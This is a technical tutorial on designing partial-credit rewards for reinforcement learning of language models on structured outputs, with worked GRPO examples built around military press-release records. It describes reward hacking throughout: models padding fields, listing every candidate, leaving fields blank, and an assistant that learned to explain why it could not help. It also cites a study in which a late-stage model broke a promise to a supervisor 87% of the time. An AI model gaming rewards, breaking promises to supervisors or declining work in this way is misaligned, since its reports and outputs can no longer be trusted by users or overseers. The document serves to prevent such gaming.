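# Designing Partial Credit Rewards for Structured Outputs That Resist Gaming

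## What partial credit is and how a model can exploit it

In language model training, partial credit is a reward for a partly correct answer, set between the rewards for a useless answer and a perfect one. Developers use it mostly for structured outputs, which are answers with parts that a program can check separately. Examples are records with fields, lists, computer programs, and tool calls (requests in a fixed format that trigger other software).

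The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It produces an output, grading code gives the output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more probable. The verifier is the part of the grading code that compares the output with a reference answer (the gold answer), or runs tests if the output is a program. Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it mathematically as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

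The strictest reward of this kind is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole output matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Verifiers usually normalize both texts first. The version in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), for example, ignores capitalization and punctuation. Even so, exact match gives a record with one wrong field the same reward as gibberish, and on long records a model may seldom get any reward.

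Several recent projects therefore give partial credit. *olmOCR 2* (2025) describes a model that transcribes scanned pages. Its reward is the share of small pass-or-fail tests that the transcription passes, so passing four of six gives a reward of 0.67. *Extract-0* (2025) describes a model that extracts records from documents, with a reward equal to the average similarity between its fields and their gold values. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which a missing field scores zero. Such rewards give the model more to learn from, but also more ways to get reward without doing the work, since any rule that rewards part of an answer may also reward some useless answers.

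### A press release and its record

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a blog post, describes a task in which a model reads press releases from the international military force in Afghanistan and returns a record of each incident. Its example is a release about the detention of three suspected insurgents in Kandahar on 20 February 2011. Suppose the record has five fields (date, province, event type, number of people detained, and a list of named groups) and the release names two groups, the Taliban and the Haqqani network.

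*My first RL environment* (Strick van Linschoten, 2026) gives a short piece of grading code for such records. The code first parses the output as JSON, a standard text format for records, and returns 0 if that fails. A condition like this, which must hold before an output can earn any credit, is called a gate. The code then compares each field with its gold value, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, and returns the fraction of fields that match. If the list of groups counts as one field that must match in full, three possible outputs score as follows.

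| Output | Date | Province | Event type | Count | Groups | Fraction of fields | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2011-02-20 | Kandahar | detention | 3 | Taliban, Haqqani network | 1.00 | 1 |
| Partly right | 2011-02-20 | Kandahar | detention | 2 | Taliban | 0.60 | 0 |
| Malformed | a sentence of prose about a detention, with no fields | | | | | 0.00 | 0 |

The partly right record has the wrong count and lacks one of the two groups, so it scores three fifths. A more lenient verifier would give some credit for the one group the model found. It would then need rules for half-right lists and for lists that contain the right groups along with twenty wrong ones.

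### How the score becomes a training signal

Much of the work on structured outputs uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in a paper called DeepSeekMath. The trainer takes one prompt, has the model produce a group of outputs, scores them all, and asks of each how it did compared with the rest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, has 16 outputs to a group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage. For output $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ outputs, it is

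$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a group of four outputs contains the right record, two partly right records and the malformed output written as prose. If the reward is the fraction of fields that are correct, the four rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.36. The right record gets an advantage of +1.26, the partly right records get +0.14 each, and the prose gets −1.54. Under exact match, the right record would get +1.73 and the other three outputs −0.58 each, so training would discourage the partly right records as strongly as the prose.

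If all the outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *GRPO without the maths* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid tasks that are too easy. If the rewards differ, the formula rescales the differences within the group, so their absolute size doesn't matter. For example, if three outputs receive 0.60 and a fourth receives 0.62 because of a padding trick, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. One perfect answer and three failures would get the same advantages. When nothing else separates the outputs, a trick worth 0.02 points can therefore influence training as strongly as a correct answer does.

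Some developers have moved away from GRPO for long tasks. The company z.ai trained its model GLM-5.2 with PPO, an older method that compares each output's score with a second model's prediction instead of the group's mean. A model trained this way can still exploit partial credit, because the reward still determines which outputs score above the baseline.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming, or reward hacking, is a gain in reward without a gain in what the designer wanted. To put it exactly, write $R(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $Q(\pi)$ for its average quality, by the designer's own standard. Training that takes the model from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ has produced gaming if

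$$R(\pi') > R(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad Q(\pi') \le Q(\pi).$$

Suppose the user of the incident records can do nothing with an incomplete one, so $Q$ is the share of records that are entirely right. Before training, the model gets half its records entirely right and returns prose for the other half, so $R$ and $Q$ are both 0.5. After training, it gets three of the five fields right for every release, which raises the reward to 0.6 but lowers the quality to zero. The same change would be an improvement for a user who fills in gaps by hand and values each right field at a fifth of a record. The designer therefore has to say what a partly right output is worth before anyone can judge whether a model is gaming its reward.

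Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the reward ranks one higher and true quality ranks the other higher. They prove that, over the set of all policies that choose their outputs by probability, as language models do, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies just as quality does, or if one of the two measures is constant. So no partial credit formula is safe against every possible policy unless it already measures exactly what the designer wants. Any other guarantee requires restricting the policies or making assumptions about the task.

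*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict and that a useful definition needs a threshold of true quality, below which hacking has occurred. For someone about to start a training run, the model's quality before the run is a natural threshold, and the inequality above uses it. The theorem also covers only what could happen, so it doesn't establish whether a given run will find the bad policy.

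*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where rewards come from automatic checks. It considers a verifier that only accepts or rejects outputs and never rejects a correct one. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a false positive. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of false positives among them. The average reward is $p$, and the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward rises by a third but the share of correct outputs falls from 0.54 to 0.48. Moya and colleagues show that this share falls whenever the loss from a higher $q$ outweighs the gain from a higher $p$. They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, however complete it is, because the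 record would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Detecting it requires checking a sample of accepted outputs by other means.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a case in which the reward, supplied by a learned model of helpfulness, kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

Three other things can look like gaming. Ordinary error is the easiest to distinguish from it. A model that misreads "three" as "thirteen" loses the credit for the count, so its reward falls along with the quality of its output, and training discourages the mistake.

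Noise in the grading can change the reward even when the model's output stays the same. In the press-release data, 197 of the gold answers spell the province Paktia as "paktya". A model that writes "paktia" in an otherwise perfect five-field record scores 0.80. As long as the model cannot predict which gold answers have the odd spelling, it cannot learn to exploit it. If the spelling appeared in the gold answers for every release from one press office, the error would be predictable, and training could teach the model to copy it.

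Hedging is harder to tell from gaming, because a single output can be consistent with both. If a release reports arrests "in the south" without giving a province, an unsure model might leave the field blank or name both Kandahar and Helmand, and the user may prefer a blank to a guess. A model that games the reward could give the same answer, so telling them apart takes many inputs. When the release states the province, a model that hedges fills it in, while a model that games the reward still leaves a blank or names both provinces. If naming two candidates earns a higher reward than naming the likelier one, training can turn a model that hedges into one that games the reward.

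### Degenerate policies

The crudest way to game a reward is a degenerate policy, which scores well with a trick that ignores the input, or nearly does. For the incident records the main ones are these:

- List everything: name every armed group in the country for every release, so that the right ones are always among them.
- Leave everything empty: return a well-formed record with blank fields, and collect whatever the reward pays for form or for fields that really are blank.
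- Repeat the commonest value: answer "detention" every time, if most releases report detentions.
- Pad the text: write a long passage into a field, so that the gold value turns up somewhere inside it.

The best measurements concern the first. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and the researchers could compute exactly which ones decided the outcome. This let them compare the reward with a true score based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that are right) and recall (the share of right features that the model cites).

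Then they trained the model on worse verifiers. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features could never make an explanation fail. The reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and a typical late explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. Training on a verifier that measured only recall ended with a reward of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. Training on the true score itself brought it to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Random noise in the verifier weakened learning but didn't teach the model to pad its explanations. A verifier that checked only the final decision gave nearly every output full marks, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

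The direction of the main result looks solid for this task. In all ten replication runs, the model did worse with the verifier that ignored padding than with exact grading, and in seven of them the gap was more than two standard errors. The size of the gap varied a good deal, and none of the five explanations Arunkumar and colleagues tried accounted for the variation. They also worked with models of about four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

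Evidence on the other tricks is more anecdotal. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on another document-reading model, describes testing the reward on constructed answers before training. An empty answer earned a quarter of the summed score because components with nothing to compare returned a middling value, so the developers changed the rule to return zero. The same reward checked formatting by recall alone, which would have rewarded the model for styling every line of a page, so they added a penalty. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* reports that Shopify's shop assistant, Sidekick, learned something similar to the empty answer in training, which was to explain why it could not help with difficult requests. It also learned to search customers' tags, a catch-all field, for words that belonged in a proper field. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large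 Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes padding with the most common kind of reward hacking, the inflation of surface features that tend to go with high scores.

A leak may also affect a model's behaviour outside the task in which it occurs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained copies of each stage on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what users or developers want instead. Later stages shifted more towards what the documents said the grader rewards. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late stage broke a promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it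 rewards honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an early stage. The o3 results do not establish that leaky rewards were the cause. But when the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards, the average shift towards what the grader was said to reward was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the retrained version.

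## Deciding whether to give partial credit at all

The surest way to stop a model from gaming partial credit is not to give any. Exact match gives no reward for listing every candidate, padding a field, or any other output that isn't a right answer. But a model that never produces a right answer never earns a reward, so it never learns. How much this matters depends on how often the model already succeeds, which a designer can measure before training.

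### When exact match gives no signal

If the model gets a prompt entirely right with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and GRPO learns nothing from that group. With 16 outputs per group, this happens to 19% of groups when $p$ is 10%, to 85% when it is 1%, and to 98% when it is 0.1%.

The chance that an output is entirely right falls quickly as its number of parts grows. A record of 20 fields, each right 90% of the time independently of the others, is entirely right 12% of the time. If each field is right 70% of the time, fewer than one record in a thousand is entirely right. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse tasks with $n$ steps, where the model completes each step with probability $p$ once it has completed the steps it depends on. They calculate the signal-to-noise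 ratio of training, which is the size of the average update relative to its random variation. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. Under a reward for the share of steps completed, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, given some regularity conditions. At $p = 0.7$, going from 10 steps to 20 cuts the ratio to about a sixth under the all-or-nothing reward and to about seven tenths under partial credit.

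In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how the starting success rate affects the outcome. They trained several models to produce one film quotation, and another model to solve one competition mathematics problem. With an all-or-nothing reward, the share of correct outputs changed as follows.

| Model and task | Before training | After training |
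|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 3.92% | 10.2% |

Partial credit did much better in two of these cases. Rewarding outputs that needed fewer edits to match the quotation raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. On the mathematics problem, a second language model judged the output and gave credit for five intermediate results, with later ones worth much more. This raised the success rate to 92.2%. But when Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the quotation, so that it often succeeded from the start, partial credit produced fewer exact quotations than the all-or-nothing reward. They think this was probably because near misses already earned almost full reward.

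These tasks consist of a single string and a single problem, so the numbers don't give a general threshold. One model started at 3.5% and ended at 99.9%, while another started at 3.9% and ended at 10.2%.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a family of puzzles, none of which it could initially solve, even with 128 attempts at each. The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a game about programming a factory to sort robots, and were rewritten in a notation that no model had seen before. Rewarding only programs that passed every test led to no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed led to some early progress, but this levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

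The researchers then used the two rewards in sequence, starting with a warm-up on the fraction of tests passed and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the partial reward rose a little during the warm-up and then stopped rising, and no program ever passed every test. Training first on easier puzzles about matching patterns, instead of using partial credit, also got learning started, but number puzzles of similar difficulty did not help.

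*Beyond Binary* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for ordinary programming problems: giving credit for the fraction of tests passed leaves far fewer groups without a signal, but it can make the final model worse than an all-or-nothing reward would.

### How a half-right answer can stall training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for why partial credit can level off like this. In their mathematical model of training, the policy keeps a score for each possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ for its reward and $V$ for the policy's current average reward. In the simplest case, training changes the score of $y$ at the rate

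$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr).$$

An output with an above-average reward becomes more common, but the increase is proportional to how common it already is. A common output that is slightly better than average can therefore increase faster than a rare output that is much better.

One of their simulations has five possible outputs, with these starting values. The average reward is 0.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change of score |
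|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Bad (each of three) | 0.15 | −1 | −1 | −0.15 |

The mediocre output's score rises eight times as fast as the best output's. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, an output becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average score. That average rises at a rate of 0.135 here, faster than the best output's score, so the best output becomes less likely even though its score is rising.

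As the mediocre output becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output still earns 0.2 more than average, but it is now too rare to affect training much. In a real GRPO run, nearly every group would then contain only mediocre outputs with the same reward, so their advantages would all be zero.

If the mediocre output instead earns −1, like the bad ones, the average reward starts at −0.9. Only the best output earns more than that, so its probability rises from the first step.

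Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes the example. It assumes one best output, one mediocre output whose reward is above the starting average, and other outputs whose rewards are all below it. It compares training on these rewards with training on a version that gives the mediocre output the lowest reward. The extra time that training on the original rewards takes to get close to the best possible reward grows without limit as the best output becomes rarer at the start.

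The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes a single prompt, vanishingly small training steps, and training that follows the exact average update instead of an estimate from samples. It also assumes that reinforcing one output doesn't directly change the score of another. The conditions in the full version imply that the mediocre output starts with more than 88% of the probability, though the simulations show the same stall from 50%.

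The proved gap is also smaller than "however long" suggests. If the best output starts with probability $\pi_0$, the time needed is at least proportional to $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ with the mediocre reward and at most proportional to $\pi_0^{-1}$ without it. Making the best output a million times rarer at the start widens the ratio between these bounds only about threefold, though the true gap may be larger.

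In this theorem, the reward for a mediocre output equals its true value. So even if users value half-right answers, a designer may get fully right ones sooner by giving half-right answers no credit.

### The experiment with two constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on real language models with IFBench, a set of constraints on responses that a program can check, such as starting with a verb. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 outputs per group. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

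When the untrained model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the untrained model satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gave similar results.

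In the appendix, however, Shang and colleagues report some pairs of constraints with very different starting rates where the model learned both quickly under partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for some of these pairs but failed for others, often because the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. They selected pairs to illustrate each kind of behaviour, so the experiment shows that partial credit can stall training but not how often it does.

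Failure is harder to notice during training with partial credit than with an all-or-nothing reward. If an all-or-nothing run fails, its reward stays near zero, so the designer can see the problem and start again, whereas the reward in a stalled partial credit run may climb to 0.5 and stay there, which is easy to mistake for success. In one experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model first trained to avoid the right answer to the mathematics problem raised its partial credit reward to about 0.6 without ever getting the answer right. They interpret this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. For a user who needs the answer, though, this is gaming as defined earlier, because the reward rose without any improvement in quality.

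Whether rewarding a mediocre output keeps the model from learning the best one also depends on how similarly the model treats the two. Theorem 1 assumes they are unrelated. If reinforcing the mediocre output makes the best one less likely, the stall gets worse, and training may never reach the best output. If the two are similar enough, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that in some such cases partial credit does no harm and withholding it keeps the policy from ever becoming reliably right.

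This seems important for structured outputs, although the experiments don't test it on records. An incident record with the wrong count has nearly the same text as the right record, and the model probably reads the press release in much the same way to produce either, so giving partial credit may well make the right record more common. The model can name every armed group in the country, or leave every field blank, without reading the press release, so reinforcing those records is unlikely to help.

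### Why small credits are not small

A designer might hope to avoid a stall by keeping the credit small. This doesn't work while the model is failing, because GRPO rescales the differences within each group, as in the earlier example of a padding trick worth 0.02 points. Take a group of eight in which seven outputs earn 0 and one earns 0.1. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation 0.0331, so the advantage of the output that earned 0.1 is

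$$\frac{0.1 - 0.0125}{0.0331} = 2.65.$$

If the same output had earned 1, the advantage would still be 2.65. In general, if one output in a group of $G$ earns any positive reward and the rest earn 0, that output's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$.

The picture changes once another output in the group is entirely right.

| Rewards in the group of eight | Advantage of the 0.1 output | Advantage of the right output | Advantage of each zero |
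|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 0, one 0.1 | +2.65 | none in group | −0.38 |
| Seven 0, one 1 | none in group | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Six 0, one 0.1, one 1 | −0.11 | +2.63 | −0.42 |

In the last group, training slightly discourages the half-right output, which earned 0.1. If it had earned 0.5, its advantage would have been +0.90, and training would have reinforced it along with the right output.

The size of the credit therefore mainly determines when the reinforcement stops. If a group has $k$ right outputs, $m$ outputs with credit $c$, and zeros for the rest, the credit produces a positive advantage when $c > k/(G-m)$. Any credit below $1/(G-1)$ produces a negative advantage as soon as one output in the group is right, so it guides the model only while none are. That limit is about 0.14 for groups of eight and 0.067 for groups of sixteen. Keeping the credit below the limit doesn't prevent gaming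 before the first right output appears, and by then the model may have settled on whatever earned the credit.

*Agnostics* (2025), which describes training models to write code in less common programming languages, reports that Qwen 3 4B earned no reward for the first several steps of training on Fortran and OCaml. If a designer gave a small credit to any program that ran, a model in that position could collect it by writing programs that only print "0".

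### Shaping rewards and finished outputs

Reinforcement learning has a standard method for adding intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell presented it in 1999, and it goes by the name of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every stage $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step the resulting change in potential. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as is usual in training language models, the additions over a whole output of $T$ steps are

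$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every output. The final potential must also be independent of the output for the method to leave the ranking of policies unchanged, and it is set to zero by convention.

Suppose the potential of an unfinished incident record is the share of its five fields that are already right. A model that gets the date, province and event type right earns 0.2 for each. If it then gets the count and the groups wrong, it earns nothing more. When the record ends, the potential drops from 0.6 to zero, which cancels the earlier rewards and leaves a total of zero, the same as for a page of prose. Shaping can still help a trainer that rewards individual steps, because it indicates earlier which steps were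 useful. It cannot justify partial credit on a finished output, because that credit is a potential that differs from zero at the end.

Fu and colleagues deliberately let a model keep partial credit even if it never reaches the answer. Their method, progressive point matching, starts from a reference solution, from which a language model can extract intermediate results such as the lemmas of a proof. The model in training earns credit for each of these results it reaches. Under this rule alone, an attempt that reaches many intermediate results but no answer could earn more than one that finds the answer by another route, so Fu and colleagues count every intermediate result as reached once the model reaches the answer.

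They prove that the best policies under this reward are exactly the best policies under an all-or-nothing reward, provided some policy always reaches the answer. This is because, with $n$ results to reach, including the answer, an attempt can earn at most $n$, and it earns $n$ only if it reaches the answer. So a policy averages $n$ only if it always reaches the answer.

The proviso matters whenever the task is too hard or too ambiguous for any policy to be right every time. Partial credit and exact match can then favour different policies. In the earlier example, a model raised its reward from 0.5 to 0.6 by getting three fields right in every record but no record entirely right. The proof also depends on a sound check of the final answer, since a wrong answer that passed the check would earn full credit.

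When the condition holds, the same argument applies to any rule that gives full marks only to correct outputs, including the plain fraction of correct fields. It rules out a reward based only on recall, which gives full marks to a list of every group in the country, but it doesn't help a designer choose among the many rules that pass. The argument also applies only to the best policies, not to how training reaches them. In the simulation by Shang and colleagues, training stalls on the mediocre output even though the best output has the highest reward.

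The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is. On very hard mathematics problems, all-or-nothing training made no progress, while progressive point matching improved the success rate when the model was allowed to write longer reasoning.

### Choosing from measured success rates

Some developers have rejected partial credit altogether. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCoder*, describe a programming model with 14 billion parameters that the Agentica team and Together AI released in April 2025. In training, each program the model wrote earned 1 if it passed every test in a sample of the hardest ones, and 0 otherwise. They didn't give credit for the share of tests passed because it "may lead to reward hacking", with the model printing the answers to public tests or settling for simple cases. They did this as a precaution and don't report a run with partial credit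 for comparison. Leaving out partial credit probably did little harm, because the average reward was already about 0.6 early in training and the model had plenty of full successes to learn from.

A designer can find out whether a new task is in the same position by running the untrained model on a few hundred training prompts, with the group size and sampling settings that training will use. The designer should record which outputs are entirely right and which parts of each output are right. The results should be checked for each prompt separately, because an average success rate of 10% may mean that the model always solves a tenth of the prompts and never solves the rest. Establishing that a success rate is zero also takes many samples, because a model with a true rate of 2.3% on a prompt still has a 5% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

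The evidence above suggests the following order of decisions. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the threshold in the first step is a rule of thumb.

1. If at least a quarter of the groups contain both right and wrong outputs, use exact match. The model has enough to learn from, and partial credit would mostly add ways to game the reward.
2. If fewer groups do, first try to raise the rate of full success without changing the reward. Larger groups and easier prompts can help, and so can fine-tuning on gold answers. In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate on the quotation from 0.48% to 14%, and an all-or-nothing reward then took it to 98.7%. That is a favourable case, because the fine-tuning data contained the quotation itself.
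3. If full success is still rare, compare the success rates of the parts. If they are similar, partial credit is a reasonable choice. If one part is far easier than the others, there is a risk that the model will learn only that part, so use partial credit as a warm-up and switch to exact match once right outputs begin to appear. Sun and colleagues switched while the rate of full success was still below 1%.
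4. If the outputs in a group nearly all earn the same partial credit, that credit gives no signal either. The model then needs easier tasks or worked examples.

Before using partial credit in the third step, the designer should also read the most common outputs that would earn it. If many of them ignore the input, the designer should fix the rule first. During the run, the designer should plot the rate of full success separately from the reward, since a stall in full success is visible only when the two are compared.

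For the incident records, suppose the untrained model gets the date right 98% of the time, the province 90%, the event type 85%, the count 70% and the list of groups 30%. If the errors are independent, about 16% of records are entirely right and all 16 outputs fail in only about 6% of groups, so exact match is enough. If the model gets the list right only 1% of the time, about 0.5% of records are entirely right and 92% of groups give no signal. The other four fields are then far easier than the list, and partial credit sometimes stalled under that condition in the IFBench experiment. A reward for the fraction of correct fields could leave the model getting only four of the five fields right. Credit for the date would help little, because nearly every output would earn it. Credit for getting part of the list right would separate the outputs on the field that the model still has to learn.

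## Matching a single value

Exact match and partial credit both depend on how the verifier compares a field with its gold value. If the gold answer is "Kandahar", a strict comparison may reject "Kandahar province", while a lenient one may accept an answer that names both Kandahar and Helmand.

Suppose an unsure model gives probability $p_1$ to the most likely province and $p_2$ to the next most likely. A rule rewards such hedging if naming both earns a higher average reward than naming only the most likely one.

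### Comparing text

Exact match after normalization gives full reward if the output equals any accepted form of the gold value. *PiCA* (2026), a paper on search agents (models that look things up before answering), defines it over a set of acceptable answers. With $\hat y$ for the normalized output and $A(g)$ for the accepted forms of the gold value $g$,

$$r(\hat y, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y \in A(g) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

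This method ignores differences in capitalization and punctuation, and accepts any spelling on the designer's list. An answer that names two provinces gets no credit. The easiest exploit is to answer with the most common province every time, which gets credit only for the releases from that province.

Substring containment gives full reward if the gold value appears anywhere in the output. It is called "fuzzy match" in NVIDIA's documentation for an evaluation toolkit and "cover exact match" in papers on search agents. It accepts "Kandahar province" and even a full sentence. But naming both provinces earns $p_1 + p_2$, which is never less than $p_1$, and listing all 34 Afghan provinces always earns full reward. In the count field, the string "0123456789" contains every one-digit number.

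A designer can scale the credit by length, so that an output containing the gold value earns

$$r(\hat y, g) = \frac{\text{characters in } g}{\text{characters in } \hat y}.$$

Listing provinces then no longer raises the expected reward. A list earns at most a weighted average of the probabilities of the provinces on it, which can't exceed the largest of them, $p_1$. The argument fails when one value contains another. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance each to counts of 1 and 3, and 20% to 13. Answering "1" or "3" earns 0.4 on average, but "13" earns 0.6 because it gets half credit when the gold answer is 1 or 3, so the reward favours the least likely answer.

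Token overlap compares words instead of characters. The usual version is F1, which for sets of words $\hat T$ in the output and $T$ in the gold value is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat T \cap T|}{|\hat T| + |T|}.$$

Token F1 gives partial credit to answers with extra or missing words. Suppose the correct value is a one-word province name, and the two most likely provinces have probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2$. An answer that names both scores 2/3 if either is right, so it has a higher expected score than naming only the first when $\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1 + p_2) > p_1$, or $p_2 > p_1/2$. If the two are equally likely and no other province is possible, naming both scores 0.67, while naming one scores 0.5 on average. If all 34 provinces are equally likely, listing them all scores 0.057, nearly twice the average of 0.029 for a single guess.

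Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. This score gives partial credit for misspellings, but it can give as much or more to a different value. When the gold answer is "Paktia", the variant spelling "Paktya" scores 0.83 and "Paktika", a separate province, scores 0.86, so any threshold that accepts the variant spelling also accepts the wrong province. The easiest exploit is to copy the parts of a value that seldom change. For example, a date in the form 2011-02-20 with the right year and month scores at least 0.8, whatever the day.

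The table compares the rules on five outputs. The exact-match column uses a list that includes "Kandahar province" and "Paktya" as accepted forms.

| Output | Gold answer | Exact match with list | Containment | Scaled by length | Token F1 | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandahar province | Kandahar | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Kandahar, Helmand | Kandahar | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
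| All 34 provinces | Kandahar | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Paktya | Paktia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Paktika | Paktia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

All four lenient rules give the honest answer "Kandahar province" the same reward as the hedge "Kandahar, Helmand". Adjusting a threshold can't separate them, because the difference is in what the second word means.

### Search agents trained on these rewards

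Papers on search agents offer the most direct comparisons of these rules as training rewards, but their results conflict. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found token F1 much better than exact match, while *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found it slightly worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) also found F1 better, on a much smaller model.

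| Study | Model | Measure of success | Exact-match reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | Containment, 3 datasets | 39.7% | 60.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match, 7 datasets | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Exact match, 7 datasets | 29.7% | 28.8% |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Exact match, 7 datasets | 27.1% | 30.5% |

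The disagreement seems to depend more on whether the model keeps answering than on how well each rule recognizes a right answer. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the model trained on F1 gave answers about 18% longer in the first 250 steps, and later often stopped answering. Missing and wrong answers both earned zero, so nothing discouraged the model from stopping. When the researchers deducted 0.1 for skipping the search and 0.1 for skipping the answer, the F1 reward reached 42.9% on the larger model and 32.1% on the smaller, ahead of exact match on both. But their comparison did not include an exact-match run with the same deductions, so the deductions may explain the lead.

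In the study by Jayadas and colleagues, the model trained on exact match abandoned 22.8% of attempts on the harder questions, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on F1. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was right slightly more often, 38.6% to 37.8%. The researchers suspect that exact matches were so rare that many groups of outputs gave no training signal, but they didn't record the figures that would confirm this. They used groups of only five outputs and note that larger groups might have solved the problem.

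Containment did nearly as well as F1 in the comparison by Song and colleagues, at 59.5%. But they also used containment to measure success, which couldn't penalize padding, and they report that the model trained this way often surrounded the right answer with extraneous text. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes the same behaviour and attributes it to an exact-match reward. This explanation is odd because a true exact match gives no reward to a longer answer that contains the right one. The code may have checked for containment but called it exact match. A designer who adopts a library's "exact match" should therefore test it on an answer with extra text.

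### Numbers and ranges

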